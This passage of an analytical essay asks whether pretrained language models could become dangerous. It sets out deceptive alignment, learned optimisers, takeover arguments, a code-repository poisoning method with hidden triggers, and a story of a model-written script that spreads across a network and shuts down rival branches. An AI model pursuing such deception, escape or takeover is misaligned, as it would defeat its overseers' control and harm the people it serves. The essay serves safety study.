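Because of attention, the loss at a later position depends partly on work done at earlier ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, wrote the slope of the loss as a double sum:

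∇L = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

Here ℓ_j is the loss on the prediction at position j, and θ_i is the copy of the weights used at position i. The copies are identical, but treating them separately shows which position each correction applies to. The terms with j = i improve the immediate prediction, while those with j > i improve what position i computes for later positions to use. For instance, when a key appears in a detective story, a network might immediately work out who could have taken it. This does little to help predict the next word, but it helps predict the murderer's name 300 words later.

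Networks do carry useful information forward. Training may shape early computations for the sake of later tokens, which Wu and colleagues called pre-caching, or later positions may reuse what the network needed for the next token anyway, which they called breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, they removed all the terms for later positions when training some networks.

The first test was an artificial task on a stream of random numbers. Usually the network only had to repeat the current number, but at random positions it had to add up the sines of multiples of the ten previous numbers. The ordinary network learned to compute each sine as soon as the number arrived. It did this even when only one position in a hundred required the sum, so that about nine in ten of the sines were never used. The short-sighted network did only a little better than a network that always answers zero.

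The difference was much smaller on English text. A network with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with short-sighted training. A network that could not use information from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the short-sighted one kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Pre-caching mattered more in larger networks, up to the largest that Wu and colleagues tried, which had 2.8 billion parameters. These networks are tiny by 2026 standards, and the larger ones started from weights produced by ordinary pretraining, so the trend is more informative than the exact numbers.

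### Plans for a rhyme

Later researchers looked for plans inside bigger models, often using rhyming couplets, because a poet has to think of the rhyme before reaching the end of the line. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also influenced the words leading up to it.

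Haiku has had post-training, so the example does not show that pretraining alone produces such plans. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. They computed the average difference between a model's internal activity after lines with one rhyme and after lines with another, then added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a first line. The second line tended to switch to the new rhyme, and the words before the rhyme changed too. In Gemma 2 9B, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Base models showed these effects, which got stronger with size and with instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

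Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a stricter definition, under which a plan must cause the model both to produce the later word and to prepare a suitable context for it. They found very short plans that met this definition. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an", because "accountant" follows. The smallest Qwen-3 models always produced "a" in such cases, while the 14-billion-parameter model usually produced "an". It did so less often when Hanna and Ameisen switched off its internal features for "accountant" and similar planned words.

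Post-training was not necessary for this. The base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an", but worse at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a sum. Hanna and Ameisen attribute both results to the training data, since the first task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

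Longer plans were rare. When Hanna and Ameisen switched the rhyme inside the larger Qwen-3 models, the last word often changed to match, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. Maar and colleagues used a different test and did find some preparation in every model. When they removed the first line and the last word of the second, the model still filled in the right rhyme more often than chance. Both results could be right if the preparation is slight.

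Scale alone may not produce longer plans, either. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, the researchers could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a different couplet, only Gemma 3 27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept attending to the rhyming word itself. In ordinary text, the method predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

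How far a network plans seems to depend on what it has to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found mostly short plans in networks trained on an artificial grammar, but much more information about later tokens in networks trained to find paths, where the right first step depends on the destination. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so networks learn to do it only after they run out of simpler ways to lower the loss. This fits Gwern's account of the order in which networks learn, and implies that a far larger base model would plan further ahead than the ones tested so far.

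### Planning a text and planning to change the world

Planning a rhyme and planning to change the world both involve representing an end point and finding steps that lead to it. During pretraining, though, the poem already exists. Expecting "rabbit" early lowers the loss because the poet was already leading up to it. In the double sum, the terms for later positions pass through the lists of numbers inside the network, but not through the tokens, which are fixed. So no term rewards the network for predicting a word because it would make the rest of the text turn out in a particular way.

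To predict a letter asking a bank for a loan well, a network may need to represent that the writer wants the money, and it may prepare for the request several sentences in advance. But its loss on the letter is the same whether the bank said yes or no. If a developer instead had the model write such letters and rewarded it for every loan granted, training would favour whatever persuaded banks, including lies. Pretraining also puts less pressure on a model to plan than reinforcement learning does, according to Hanna and Ameisen. If a network fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", teacher forcing in pretraining supplies the correct "an" anyway, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to continue from its own mistake.

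Once people use the model, the plans in its text do affect the world. A base model continuing the letter might write a very persuasive one, and a bank might pay out. On the simulator account, the aim belongs to the simulated character and lasts only as long as the text is about that character, so a plan inside one text is poor evidence of a goal that the network pursues across all texts. The letter can still do harm, and a user can prompt the model to play such a character on purpose.

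### What the argument leaves open

The argument covers only what pretraining rewards, and a network may acquire more than that. Two networks might have the same loss even though one of them would pursue a goal on some kind of text that the training data never included. Pretraining would not reward that goal, but it would not remove it either. Pretraining does put some pressure on a network to lose useless machinery, because the same weights could be helping with prediction, but in a very large network a little of it might barely affect its predictions. Size therefore matters, because although the formula is the same for every network, a bigger network has room for more that the formula does not determine.

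janus accepted that the simulator account holds only if the network has really learned to predict and has not picked up some other objective. The essay's footnotes also allow that a network might use goal-directed methods internally to get its predictions right, and mention a possible implication of Gwern's view, that any good model of the world must learn the same kind of optimising as an agent. Such a process inside the network would be a learned optimiser, and its objective might not be prediction. Nor does the loss settle what a network will do when its prediction can influence the outcome, because during pretraining that never happens.

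## How danger could arise inside a pure predictor

A goal that pretraining never rewarded would have to get into the network some other way. People were arguing about how this might happen long before large language models existed. Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) attacked the idea of a safe AI that only answers questions. In the comments, a reader called Shane proposed a more modest machine that absorbs data, maintains a huge probability distribution and has no goals. Shane called it "a really fancy version of GZIP", the file compression program. Compression and prediction are closely related because predictable text takes fewer bits to store.

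Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the machine searched through many kinds of compression programs and the best one contained an AI with its own goals. Shane agreed that this could be a problem, but he had in mind a fixed statistical method that never runs new programs. Yudkowsky then asked whether such a method could infer Newton's laws, since he thought it was too weak to count as an oracle if it couldn't.

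Gradient descent cannot make a transformer implement every possible program, but some settings of the weights amount to small programs, and one of those could be a learned optimiser.

### The argument that imitation is safe

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind doubt that this would end in catastrophe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), they point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. A model that did both would be easy to tell from a person. Training pushes the model towards text that nobody could tell from a person's, and a more advanced learner gets closer to this. Anyone who expects a catastrophe therefore needs to explain carefully where the imitation would fail.

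That conclusion is only about extinction, so it leaves misuse and smaller disasters open. It also concerns a model that imitates humans, whereas a base model imitates whatever wrote its training text, which now includes other AI systems.

A related theorem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) makes the observation more exact. It concerns an imitator that can query the person it imitates about what to do, and does so less and less often as it learns. If an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. A base model cannot query anyone, and it has to continue any prompt, including prompts unlike anything in its training text.

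No one has ever taken over the world, but this is partly because no one could, so history is weak evidence of what a person with that power would do. This matters little for a model with only human abilities, but the question is about models that might have more.

A network that imitates people well on average can still imitate them badly at rare tokens. Suppose it imitates people perfectly except at one token in a billion, where it gives the human choice a probability of one in a million instead of one half. The extra loss at that token is about 13, which raises the average loss by 0.000000013, too little for any developer to notice. But something would have to cause these lapses, and cause them where they do great harm. Cohen and Hutter examine and reject six accounts of how that might happen.

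### A planner inside the network

The oldest account comes from Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness*, and Cohen and Hutter call it the attention director argument. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that only answers questions still "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to choose what information to gather and which lines of thought to follow, and these choices take powerful optimisation. For an imitator, the argument is that very good prediction needs some part of the network to direct the rest, with accurate prediction as its goal. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with control of the world's resources, so this part would try to gain that control.

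Cohen and Hutter call such a part a subagent, and consider how it could represent the effects of its choices. During training, each choice has affected only its own calculation, and the subagent's job ends when the prediction comes out. It could represent its choices as moves inside a short calculation, or as events in a computer on Earth that might affect the people outside. Both representations fit everything that has happened so far. The first is much simpler, so by Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, the subagent would not take the second seriously.

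Cohen and Hutter argue that the second representation requires something extra, even if a network that predicts people already has a good model of the Earth, including its computers. To compare possible actions, including those it will not take, the subagent needs a rule for how each one would change the state of one particular computer, and knowledge of the Earth does not include that rule. Similarly, a person can know a railway timetable by heart without knowing that the switch on their desk moves the points outside the station. The subagent is also unlikely to find the connection by accident, because engineers work hard to stop calculations from affecting anything outside the machine.

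This rebuttal works well for a base model, which makes each prediction in a fixed number of steps and cannot fetch data or extra computing time along the way. Yudkowsky's oracle, by contrast, gathered its own information and rewrote its own code. The rebuttal is weaker if a model writes out long chains of reasoning and reads them back, because its choices then affect more than a single calculation. The rebuttal also assumes that gradient descent prefers simple representations, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved for large transformers.

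In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself contain the ability to do so. Cohen and Hutter describe a "rational subroutine argument", in which this internal reasoner then discovers that controlling people is the best way to reach its goals.

They find two mistakes in this. First, a network that predicts humans needs only to plan as humans do, which is fairly well and a bit lazily, not in a way that would commandeer every resource in reach. Second, and more basically, a planning procedure only returns a plan. If a network imitating a factory manager works out which emails and payments would get some computers built, somebody still has to send the emails and make the payments before any computer gets built.

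Cohen and Hutter allow one exception. If the procedure's possible actions consisted of writing values into the same memory cells that hold its answer, producing the plan would also carry it out. But people don't plan in terms of a computer's memory cells, so imitating people never requires this kind of planning.

Yudkowsky's sentence is probably true, and the small plans for rhymes that researchers have found in base models are modest evidence for it. These plans show that the models can plan, but not that anything in the network uses this ability for its own purposes. People can also supply the missing step by connecting a model's output to an email account.

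### A planner that behaves well during training

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, described deceptive alignment, the possibility that worries many safety researchers most. In the version that applies to imitators, the network contains a subagent with its own goal. The subagent represents itself as part of a computer program that training alters whenever the program predicts badly. It therefore predicts well throughout training to keep its weights as they are, and pursues its own goal after release. Its loss on the training text is the same as an honest predictor's.

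The 2019 paper argued only that deceptive alignment could happen. Its examples came from reinforcement learning, as Cohen and Hutter point out, so those examples are little evidence about imitators. Cohen and Hutter also doubt that a subagent would acquire the necessary beliefs. Nothing in pretraining requires the subagent to represent a world that continues after the next change to the weights. The subagent also doesn't need a view about which part of the world it is, since existing planning programs work without one.

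They then argue that the subagent could not protect itself even if it had these beliefs. To do well in training, the network must contain a part that imitates people, and the subagent's only useful job is to let that part's output through. A constant "yes" would do this job equally well, and the subagent's weights would be more useful if they helped with prediction. Gradient descent should therefore remove the subagent over time. Similarly, if developers train a network to recognise both the subjects of pictures and the performers in recordings, and then continue with pictures alone, it gradually loses its ability to recognise performers.

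How quickly this would happen depends on details. Suppose the subagent controls a switch whose value s runs from 0 (block the imitation) to 1 (let it through), and the network computes s from an internal score with the usual S-shaped function. The slope of s with respect to the score is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when s is 0.9999. A switch that is almost fully on passes back almost no correction, so the machinery behind it could survive for a long time. However, the same flat slope means that gradient descent gets almost no signal to build the machinery in the first place. Cohen and Hutter say that this part of their argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network and gets more complicated if the same weights serve both the imitator and the subagent.

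Hubinger is also fairly optimistic about predictors. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), he, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that prediction was the easiest training objective they knew of to instil without the network acquiring some other goal instead. They compared how much information an honest network and a deceptive one must store. An honest network stores the training goal. A deceptive one stores some simple long-term goal and infers from its model of the world what training requires. If the training goal is complicated, such as satisfying human preferences, the deceptive network may be the simpler of the two, and gradient descent may be more likely to produce it. But "give the likely next token" is a very simple goal for a network that already has a detailed model of the world, so an honest predictor needs to store little or no more than a deceptive one.

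Pretraining is also less likely to produce deception because a network can predict most text without any knowledge of its own situation, which deception requires. Deception also requires giving up something now for a later benefit, and pretraining does not directly reward that.

Hubinger and colleagues still don't consider the problem trivial. An honest network also has to store a rule for which text it is predicting. They compare the training data to a camera pointed at the world, and the network has to predict what this camera would show in situations it has never recorded. The right rule might be longer than a deceptive one. Knowing about its own situation will eventually help a network predict some text, such as papers about AI models. And to predict people who have long-term plans, a network needs mechanisms for long-term planning, which later training could redirect to other uses.

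They think reinforcement learning makes that last change especially likely. Developers often try to limit such changes by penalising a model for moving away from its base model, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that this does not reliably keep the model safe.

Nobody can yet measure how many bits a large network uses to store a goal, or tell whether the honest version is as short as Hubinger and colleagues suppose. But both sides, including the people who proposed the danger, agree that deceptive alignment is less likely in a base model than in one trained on a complicated reward.

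### Wrong explanations of the text

A network could also become dangerous by learning an explanation that fits all of its training text but leads to a dangerous continuation. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that a network trained to imitate human decisions should learn something close to the planning process behind them. "Do this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do this as a person would". A network that learned the simpler rule would plan better than any human, and the best plan for almost any goal might begin with taking over the world.

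Cohen and Hutter object that a network has to account for all of its training text, most of which shows ordinary human behaviour. A rule that predicts human behaviour nearly everywhere but perfect planning in a few special contexts is more complicated than one that predicts human behaviour throughout. Human effort also does not look like perfect planning. A writer may spend hours on a paper's wording, but that is very different from taking over the planet to make sure the wording is right.

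Their argument is stronger than Krueger's. A network trained on the games of ordinary chess players lowers its loss by learning their blunders, and a larger network should learn them more exactly. A weaker version of Krueger's point still holds. In arithmetic, the correct answer is probably easier to learn than the pattern of people's mistakes, so a network might make fewer mistakes than the people it learned from, though that is far short of planning to take over the world.

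The strangest of the six arguments comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who published it in 2016. He thinks it might apply to real systems but is not confident that it does. Cohen and Hutter named it after the demon that Descartes imagined feeding him false experiences. The argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. This weighting is called the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior.

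Some very short programs describe simple laws of physics, and a universe with simple laws may eventually contain intelligent beings. These beings might suspect that someone's predictor is running their universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains how they could benefit from changing their universe's output, which would change that predictor's predictions. They could broadcast data that matches ours until the predictor gives their program a high weight, then insert an error when it would lead us to build an AI that serves them.

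Christiano gave a more vivid version in the discussion under Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). A very old civilisation discovers that a tiny idealised computer with 22 internal states can generate its entire physics, and takes this as a hint that somebody chose the physics for its simplicity. It uses a small part of its resources to send signals to the outside, such as patterns of star-sized clumps of matter or an enormous number of cameras. Even if the civilisation has only a 1% chance of trying this, its program loses just 7 bits in the competition with other programs.

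Cohen replied that the beings would never find out which of their actions reached the outside, because being intelligent does not help them guess if they know nothing about how the output works. Christiano answered that they could try many channels at once and ignore the ones they cannot control. He challenged Cohen to find a rule for extracting a camera's readings that was not more complicated than some rule the beings could exploit.

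The later paper instead argues that however the beings decide what to broadcast, a program could make the same selection directly, without the beings. "These data come from a randomly chosen important world" is shorter than "these data come from beings who decided to broadcast a randomly chosen important world". Both explanations still have to specify the Earth and the place on it where someone collected the data, so including the beings doesn't shorten that part. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds the objection that no computer can calculate the universal prior, so beings inside one of its programs could not calculate it either, or simulate anyone else who did, at least not in the strict sense.

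For a transformer, it hardly matters who is right. Even Kokotajlo's GPT-7 would do only about 2 × 10^17 arithmetic operations per token, at roughly two per parameter, which is too few to simulate a universe from its physical laws to the evolution of intelligent life. A network could still pick up a related idea from its training text. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor might assign a high probability to its data coming from a simulation run by some future AI, and then predict that the simulated world suddenly changes. The predictor could do this without running a simulation itself, but they give no evidence that networks give the hypothesis significant weight.

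The character destiny argument comes from Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). A network reads text that resembles the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI, treats its own recent output as part of the story, and continues the story to its usual ending. Gwern thought this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

Cohen and Hutter reply that such text is rarely the best explanation of what the network has read, unless somebody arranges it. Somebody did in 2023 with ChaosGPT, a program that told a language model to destroy humanity. Even then, the network would be imitating a human author, and human authors do not know how to take over the world. A novelist can write that a machine "seized the power grid" without explaining how, so connecting the novelist's keyboard to the internet would not make it happen.

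This is a good answer to the claim that a story would lead to extinction, but a weaker one to the claim that it could do damage. Human authors cannot write a working plan for world conquest, but some can write working malware, and a network that imitates them may be able to as well. The answer also depends on the network having only fictional AIs to imitate. As the training text includes more records of real AI systems at work, a network continuing a story about an AI can draw on actual sequences of commands.

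### Predicting a misaligned AI

A network asked for text of better than human quality may predict what an AI would write, even if the prompt contains no story. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. An exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. They also had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, and it ended with a line crediting "an AI writer". They acknowledge that the model's post-training may have made it more likely to describe its text that way.

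Bayes' rule shows how strong the effect could be:

P(author | text) = P(text | author) × P(author) / Σ P(text | other) × P(other)

The sum runs over all possible authors, including the one in question. Suppose that before reading a research paper, a network gives a 98.9% probability that a person wrote it, 1% that a harmless AI did and 0.1% that a misaligned AI did. All the numbers here are invented. The second column of the table lists the chances that a person, a harmless AI and a misaligned AI, in that order, would write opening pages of a certain quality. The other columns give the probabilities for each kind of author after the network has read those pages.

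| Opening pages | Chance of writing them | Person | Harmless AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.1; 0.2; 0.2 | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Brilliant | 0.0001; 0.02; 0.02 | 31.0% | 62.7% | 6.3% |
| Better than any known human work | 0.00000001; 0.001; 0.001 | 0.1% | 90.8% | 9.1% |

In the last row, the products are about 10^-8 for a person, 10^-5 for a harmless AI and 10^-6 for a misaligned one. Nearly all the probability goes to the AIs, and a base model would continue the paper as a misaligned AI in about one of every eleven samples. Better opening pages would not raise this much further, because only one in eleven of the possible AI authors is misaligned. But a misaligned AI may have more reason to publish an astonishing paper, if it wants to manipulate readers. If its chance of writing one were 0.1 instead of 0.001, its share of the probability would rise to 91%.

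To imitate a misaligned AI, the network only needs to have learned that such an AI could exist and roughly how it would write. It does not need to have seen a misaligned AI's writing, or to be superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a human researcher trying to behave exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher has only human intelligence. The comparison has some merit, because a persuasive fake solution to a hard problem is usually easier to write than a real one.

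However, the calculation leaves out a fourth kind of author: someone who claims more than they can deliver. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", its output began with an explanation that there is no single solution. That is a sensible prediction, because documents with such titles seldom contain what the titles describe. A title alone is therefore unlikely to make a network write as an AI of any kind. The danger comes from prompts that are hard to fake, such as many pages of work that no human could have done, and those pages are most likely to come from AI systems.

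Several methods reduce the risk, but none removes it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, such as one where a nuclear war has destroyed the chip factories but some researchers have survived and kept working. This tends to fail if the described world is too unlikely. If the network assigns a one-in-a-thousand probability that a misaligned AI already exists and can fake whatever it likes, any prompt less likely than that will tend to make the network predict that AI's output. Taking many samples also adds to the risk. If each sample has an independent probability p of coming from a misaligned AI, developers can expect about one such sample in every 1/p. They could also remove machine-written text from the training data, or use only older text.

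The simplest precaution is for users to limit what they ask for. They can make their requests gradually more ambitious and stop when the answers no longer improve, since going further would only add risk. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach can get a model to do anything that some conceivable group of humans could do, but nothing beyond that.

A misaligned author matters much less when a computer can check the work, as with formal proofs, because a false proof fails the check no matter who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues were not very hopeful about this approach, because people can formally verify almost none of what they want from a powerful AI, and the output may still manipulate a human who reads it.

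### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Predictions can also cause harm by changing what they predict. In another invented example, all of a bank's customers read a model's forecast of whether the bank will fail this month. If the forecast gives a 10% chance of failure, most customers stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If the forecast gives 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing.

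Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, but their expected losses differ. The calm forecast has an expected loss of −(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9), or about 0.33, and the alarming one has an expected loss of about 0.06. A forecaster that always picked the prediction with the lowest expected loss would therefore ruin the bank, because a ruined bank is easier to predict.

Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example in which a model predicts that a share price will fall, so people sell and the price falls. This could happen even if everyone knew about the problem, because each shareholder would still be better off selling before the others do.

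During pretraining, a network's predictions don't influence what happens, so it doesn't learn to choose among accurate predictions or to ignore its own influence. Once its predictions do have influence, its behaviour depends on how it generalises. If asked how likely a bank is to fail, it might estimate how often similar banks fail and give a low figure, which would then turn out to be right. Or it might imitate one of the many economists in its training text who discuss how forecasts affect markets.

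Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about a network that deliberately seeks stable, easily predicted outcomes. Such outcomes are not usually good for people, and the researchers note that live humans are harder to predict than dead ones. The network would have to try to change the world to make its predictions accurate, which pretraining does not reward. Even without that goal, an ordinary base model could accidentally cause harm if a prompt full of worried news reports led it to write an alarming forecast, which would come true if enough people believed it.

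One remedy is for people to commit in advance to ignoring a forecast if a random number generator produces a certain result. They then ask the model what would happen in that case, when no one reads its forecast. This removes the forecast's direct influence, but any forecasts other models make of the same event can still affect it, and may resemble the first model's.

### What scale changes

A larger training run would affect these mechanisms differently, and several of them depend more on the training text or on how people use the model:

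| Mechanism | Effect of more scale | What it needs from data or use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | More internal calculation to direct | Long reasoning that the model reads back |
| Rational subroutine | Better plans | People or software to carry out the plans |
| Deceptive alignment | More room for a subagent and more knowledge of training | Text about how developers train AI; reinforcement learning raises the risk |
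| Simplicity of optimality | Less likely where the text shows human mistakes | Tasks on which people rarely make mistakes |
| Cartesian demon | Almost none at any size people could build | Nothing specific |
| Character destiny | A more competent AI character | Prompts or training text about AI takeovers |
| Predicting a misaligned AI | Better guesses about the author and a better imitation | Requests for superhuman work; machine-written text |
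| Self-fulfilling prediction | Little directly, though people may trust better forecasts more | Many readers who act on the same forecast |

A larger network has more room for learned optimisers and benefits more from planning, but it also imitates people more closely, and Cohen and Hutter's case for safety relies on close imitation. Their case is strongest for prompts that resemble the training text.

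Changes in the training data could increase the danger even if networks stopped growing and users asked for nothing beyond human ability. Suppose that people write only half of the papers in some future training set, harmless AIs write 45% and misaligned AIs write 5%. With the same chances as in the first row of the authorship table, the probability that a misaligned AI wrote a merely competent opening rises from 0.2% to 6.7%.

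## How a predictor is turned into an agent

Most of the mechanisms described so far work only if training produces something inside the network that nobody intended. Turning a predictor into an agent on purpose is much easier. The usual method is a scaffold, ordinary software that feeds a model's outputs back to it and connects them to tools.

A simple scaffold writes a prompt containing a goal, a list of permitted commands and a record of everything done so far. The model continues the text, and the scaffold searches the continuation for a command. It runs the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. A programmer can write this loop in an afternoon without changing the model's pretrained weights.

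In this loop, unlike in pretraining, the network's predictions affect what it reads next. If it writes a command that deletes a file, the next list of files it reads is shorter. The network gets no reward for this and learns nothing from it, but together with the loop it can pursue the goal in the prompt.

### Routes to goal-directed behaviour

The most common way to turn a predictor into an agent is to have it imitate a person. The prompt describes, for example, a capable engineer, and the model writes what such a person would do next. When a scaffold carries out the commands, the result is real goal-directed behaviour, though the actions are only about as clever as those of the people in the training text. If the model imitates someone decent, its actions should be fairly harmless too.

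Users don't always know whom the model is imitating. An attacker could publish code repositories in which harmful programs follow long stretches of predictable text, which are common in models' writing but rare in human code. A model trained on these repositories might later write such a stretch itself and then continue with an attack, although neither its developer nor its user asked for one.

Users can also state an outcome and have the model fill in the action that led to it. For example, a user could write that a concert sold out by Friday because of what the promoter did on Monday, and have the model continue the text with what the promoter did. Decision transformers, a kind of network that plays games, work this way. They learn from records of games labelled with their scores, and play well when prompted with a high score.

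Another possibility is for the scaffold to search. It has the model propose many actions and predict the result of each, then carries out the action with the best forecast. The table compares these methods for the concert, with invented figures:

| Promoter's action | How often promoters do it | Chance of selling out | Share of answers if the prompt says the concert sold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email past customers | 90% | 20% | 78.1% |
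| Cut the price | 9.9% | 50% | 21.5% |
| Spread a false story that the band is splitting up | 0.1% | 95% | 0.4% |

A model that imitates promoters lies once in a thousand samples. If it is told that the concert sold out and predicts what the promoter did, it lies about four times in a thousand. A scaffold that searches for the action with the best chance of success lies every time. The prompt can also give a more extreme outcome, such as the concert selling out within an hour. If the chance of that is 50% with the lie, and 0.01% and 0.1% with the other two actions, the lie makes up 73% of the answers. The model's predictions are accurate in all these cases, and it doesn't have the goal of selling tickets.

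Some people hope that asking a trained network for a desired outcome is safer than reinforcement learning, because the network learns to reproduce bad play as faithfully as good play and the user asks for good play only after training, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the whole network towards high scores. Critics reply that a simulated agent with a harmful plan is almost as much of a problem as a real one. The table supports the critics when the requested outcome is extreme and the optimists when it is ordinary.

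Reinforcement learning can also turn a predictor into an agent. It may strengthen any of these behaviours that the pretrained weights already support, or create new ones. The last and most speculative route is a learned optimiser. Unlike the other routes, it could make even plain text prediction unsafe.

### A program that calls the model

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, describes how a harmless-looking answer could turn into an agent. In the story, a careful developer has a GPT with better intuition than any person who ever lived. It has no wants and no memory between calls, and each pass through the network is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought.

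The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script. The script calls the model to list ideas, calls it again to turn each idea into a program, and runs all the programs.

To write this script, the model only had to know that language models can write small programs and that a helpful expert might use one. But the script has a goal and a routine for pursuing it, so it is already a crude agent.

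Veedrac then imagines somebody running the script. It might crash, or it might place a dozen orders for paperclips. One of the calls might also return a suggestion to include the time left in later calls, which would require rewriting the parent program. In this scenario, the rewritten program produces further improvements, and the programs spread to other computers on the local network. One branch starts to keep its results in a database, becomes better organised than the others and shuts them down. The system as a whole is now improving itself, although the model it calls is no smarter than before.

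Veedrac argues that very good answers to broad questions are dangerous in themselves because they make dangerous tools available. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, the next-best answer may be a script that calls a different model.

The story depends on more than pretraining, however. The developer has fine-tuned the model a little to be plausible, informative and honest, and the prompt introduces it as smart and helpful. A base model gives a likely answer rather than the best one, so it would probably answer a question about paperclips by naming a shop, as most people do.

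In Veedrac's main story, the developer reads the script, understands it and doesn't run it. Veedrac concedes that this would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the script run, and that it is easier to avoid optimising the wrong things when there is no agent. Since 2022, though, running code written by a model has become routine, so fewer people would now stop to read the script.

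The escalation is the least convincing part. The model has to guess the name of the command that calls it. The script as printed also misspells one of its variables, so each request for a program would contain an empty suggestion. Veedrac answers that only one branch needs to succeed. If a branch needs 100 correct steps and gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds 0.6% of the time, and with 500 independent branches there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. But branches that call the same network tend to make the same mistakes, and some part of the system has to recognise which branch worked.

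### Why base models made poor agents

Scaffolds around early language models produced agents that worked only occasionally, and base models were especially awkward to use. A log of computer commands contains both the commands and the computer's replies, so a base model continuing the log may invent a reply instead of stopping for the real one. It may also end the document and begin another. Programmers can cut off the invented replies, but they can't easily stop a model from drifting from the task.

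A deeper problem is that, because of teacher forcing, the network never had to recover from its own errors during pretraining. When the model runs in a loop, a wrong command stays in the record, and the model predicts what usually follows such a command. Often that is another wrong command, because people who make one beginner's mistake tend to make more. The web also contains far more finished work than records of people trying things, failing and changing course over several days.

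None of this proves that base models lack the ability to act as agents. Vladimir Nesov argued in 2025 that they might have it without anyone having found a way to bring it out. Nesov compared this to long reasoning, in which a model tries possibilities, recognises dead ends and avoids similar ones later, sometimes for 100,000 tokens. Prompts such as "let's think step by step" never produced this kind of reasoning, and adding "Wait" to make a prompted model continue helped only briefly.

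Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produced long reasoning. Researchers then found that fine-tuning on about a thousand written-out examples, a collection called s1, could also bring it out. Before 2025, someone who tested models only with prompts would have concluded that models couldn't reason at length.

Nesov thought agency might be similar. It could be latent in a model Nesov called GPT-5.5, but prompting might bring it out only in a much larger GPT-8. A thousand good examples, or reinforcement learning, could bring it out of the smaller model. On this view the base model is safe as it stands, because an ability that nobody can elicit cannot control what the model does. But a company that publishes the weights cannot be sure they will stay safe, since somebody else may produce the thousand examples later.

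Nesov's opponent in the exchange thought that pretraining had never taught agency. Asking models to reason step by step had improved test scores almost immediately, an early sign of the longer reasoning to come. No similar prompt was known for agents, and telling a model to be madly obsessed with its goal did not help it reach the goal. The opponent had expected agency to appear by GPT-4, if at all, and saw no reason why the threshold should be GPT-8 instead.

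The small size of the fine-tuning set is evidence for Nesov's view. A thousand examples of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 14 trillion in the scaling example for a 700-billion-parameter network. That is very little text for learning a complicated skill from scratch. However, the s1 examples came from a model that had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and the s1 team used them to fine-tune a model that had already had instruction tuning. The result therefore shows that long reasoning is easy to bring out of such a model once another system has discovered it, but not that pretraining alone had put it there.

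The opponent's strongest point is the absence of early signs of the ability, but this depends on how hard people had looked and which prompts they tried. The capable agents of 2026 do not settle whether post-training reveals the ability or creates it, because they were post-trained on far more than a thousand examples. The answer matters less for safety, since developers can build an agent on pretrained weights either way.

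### Does the distinction give any safety?

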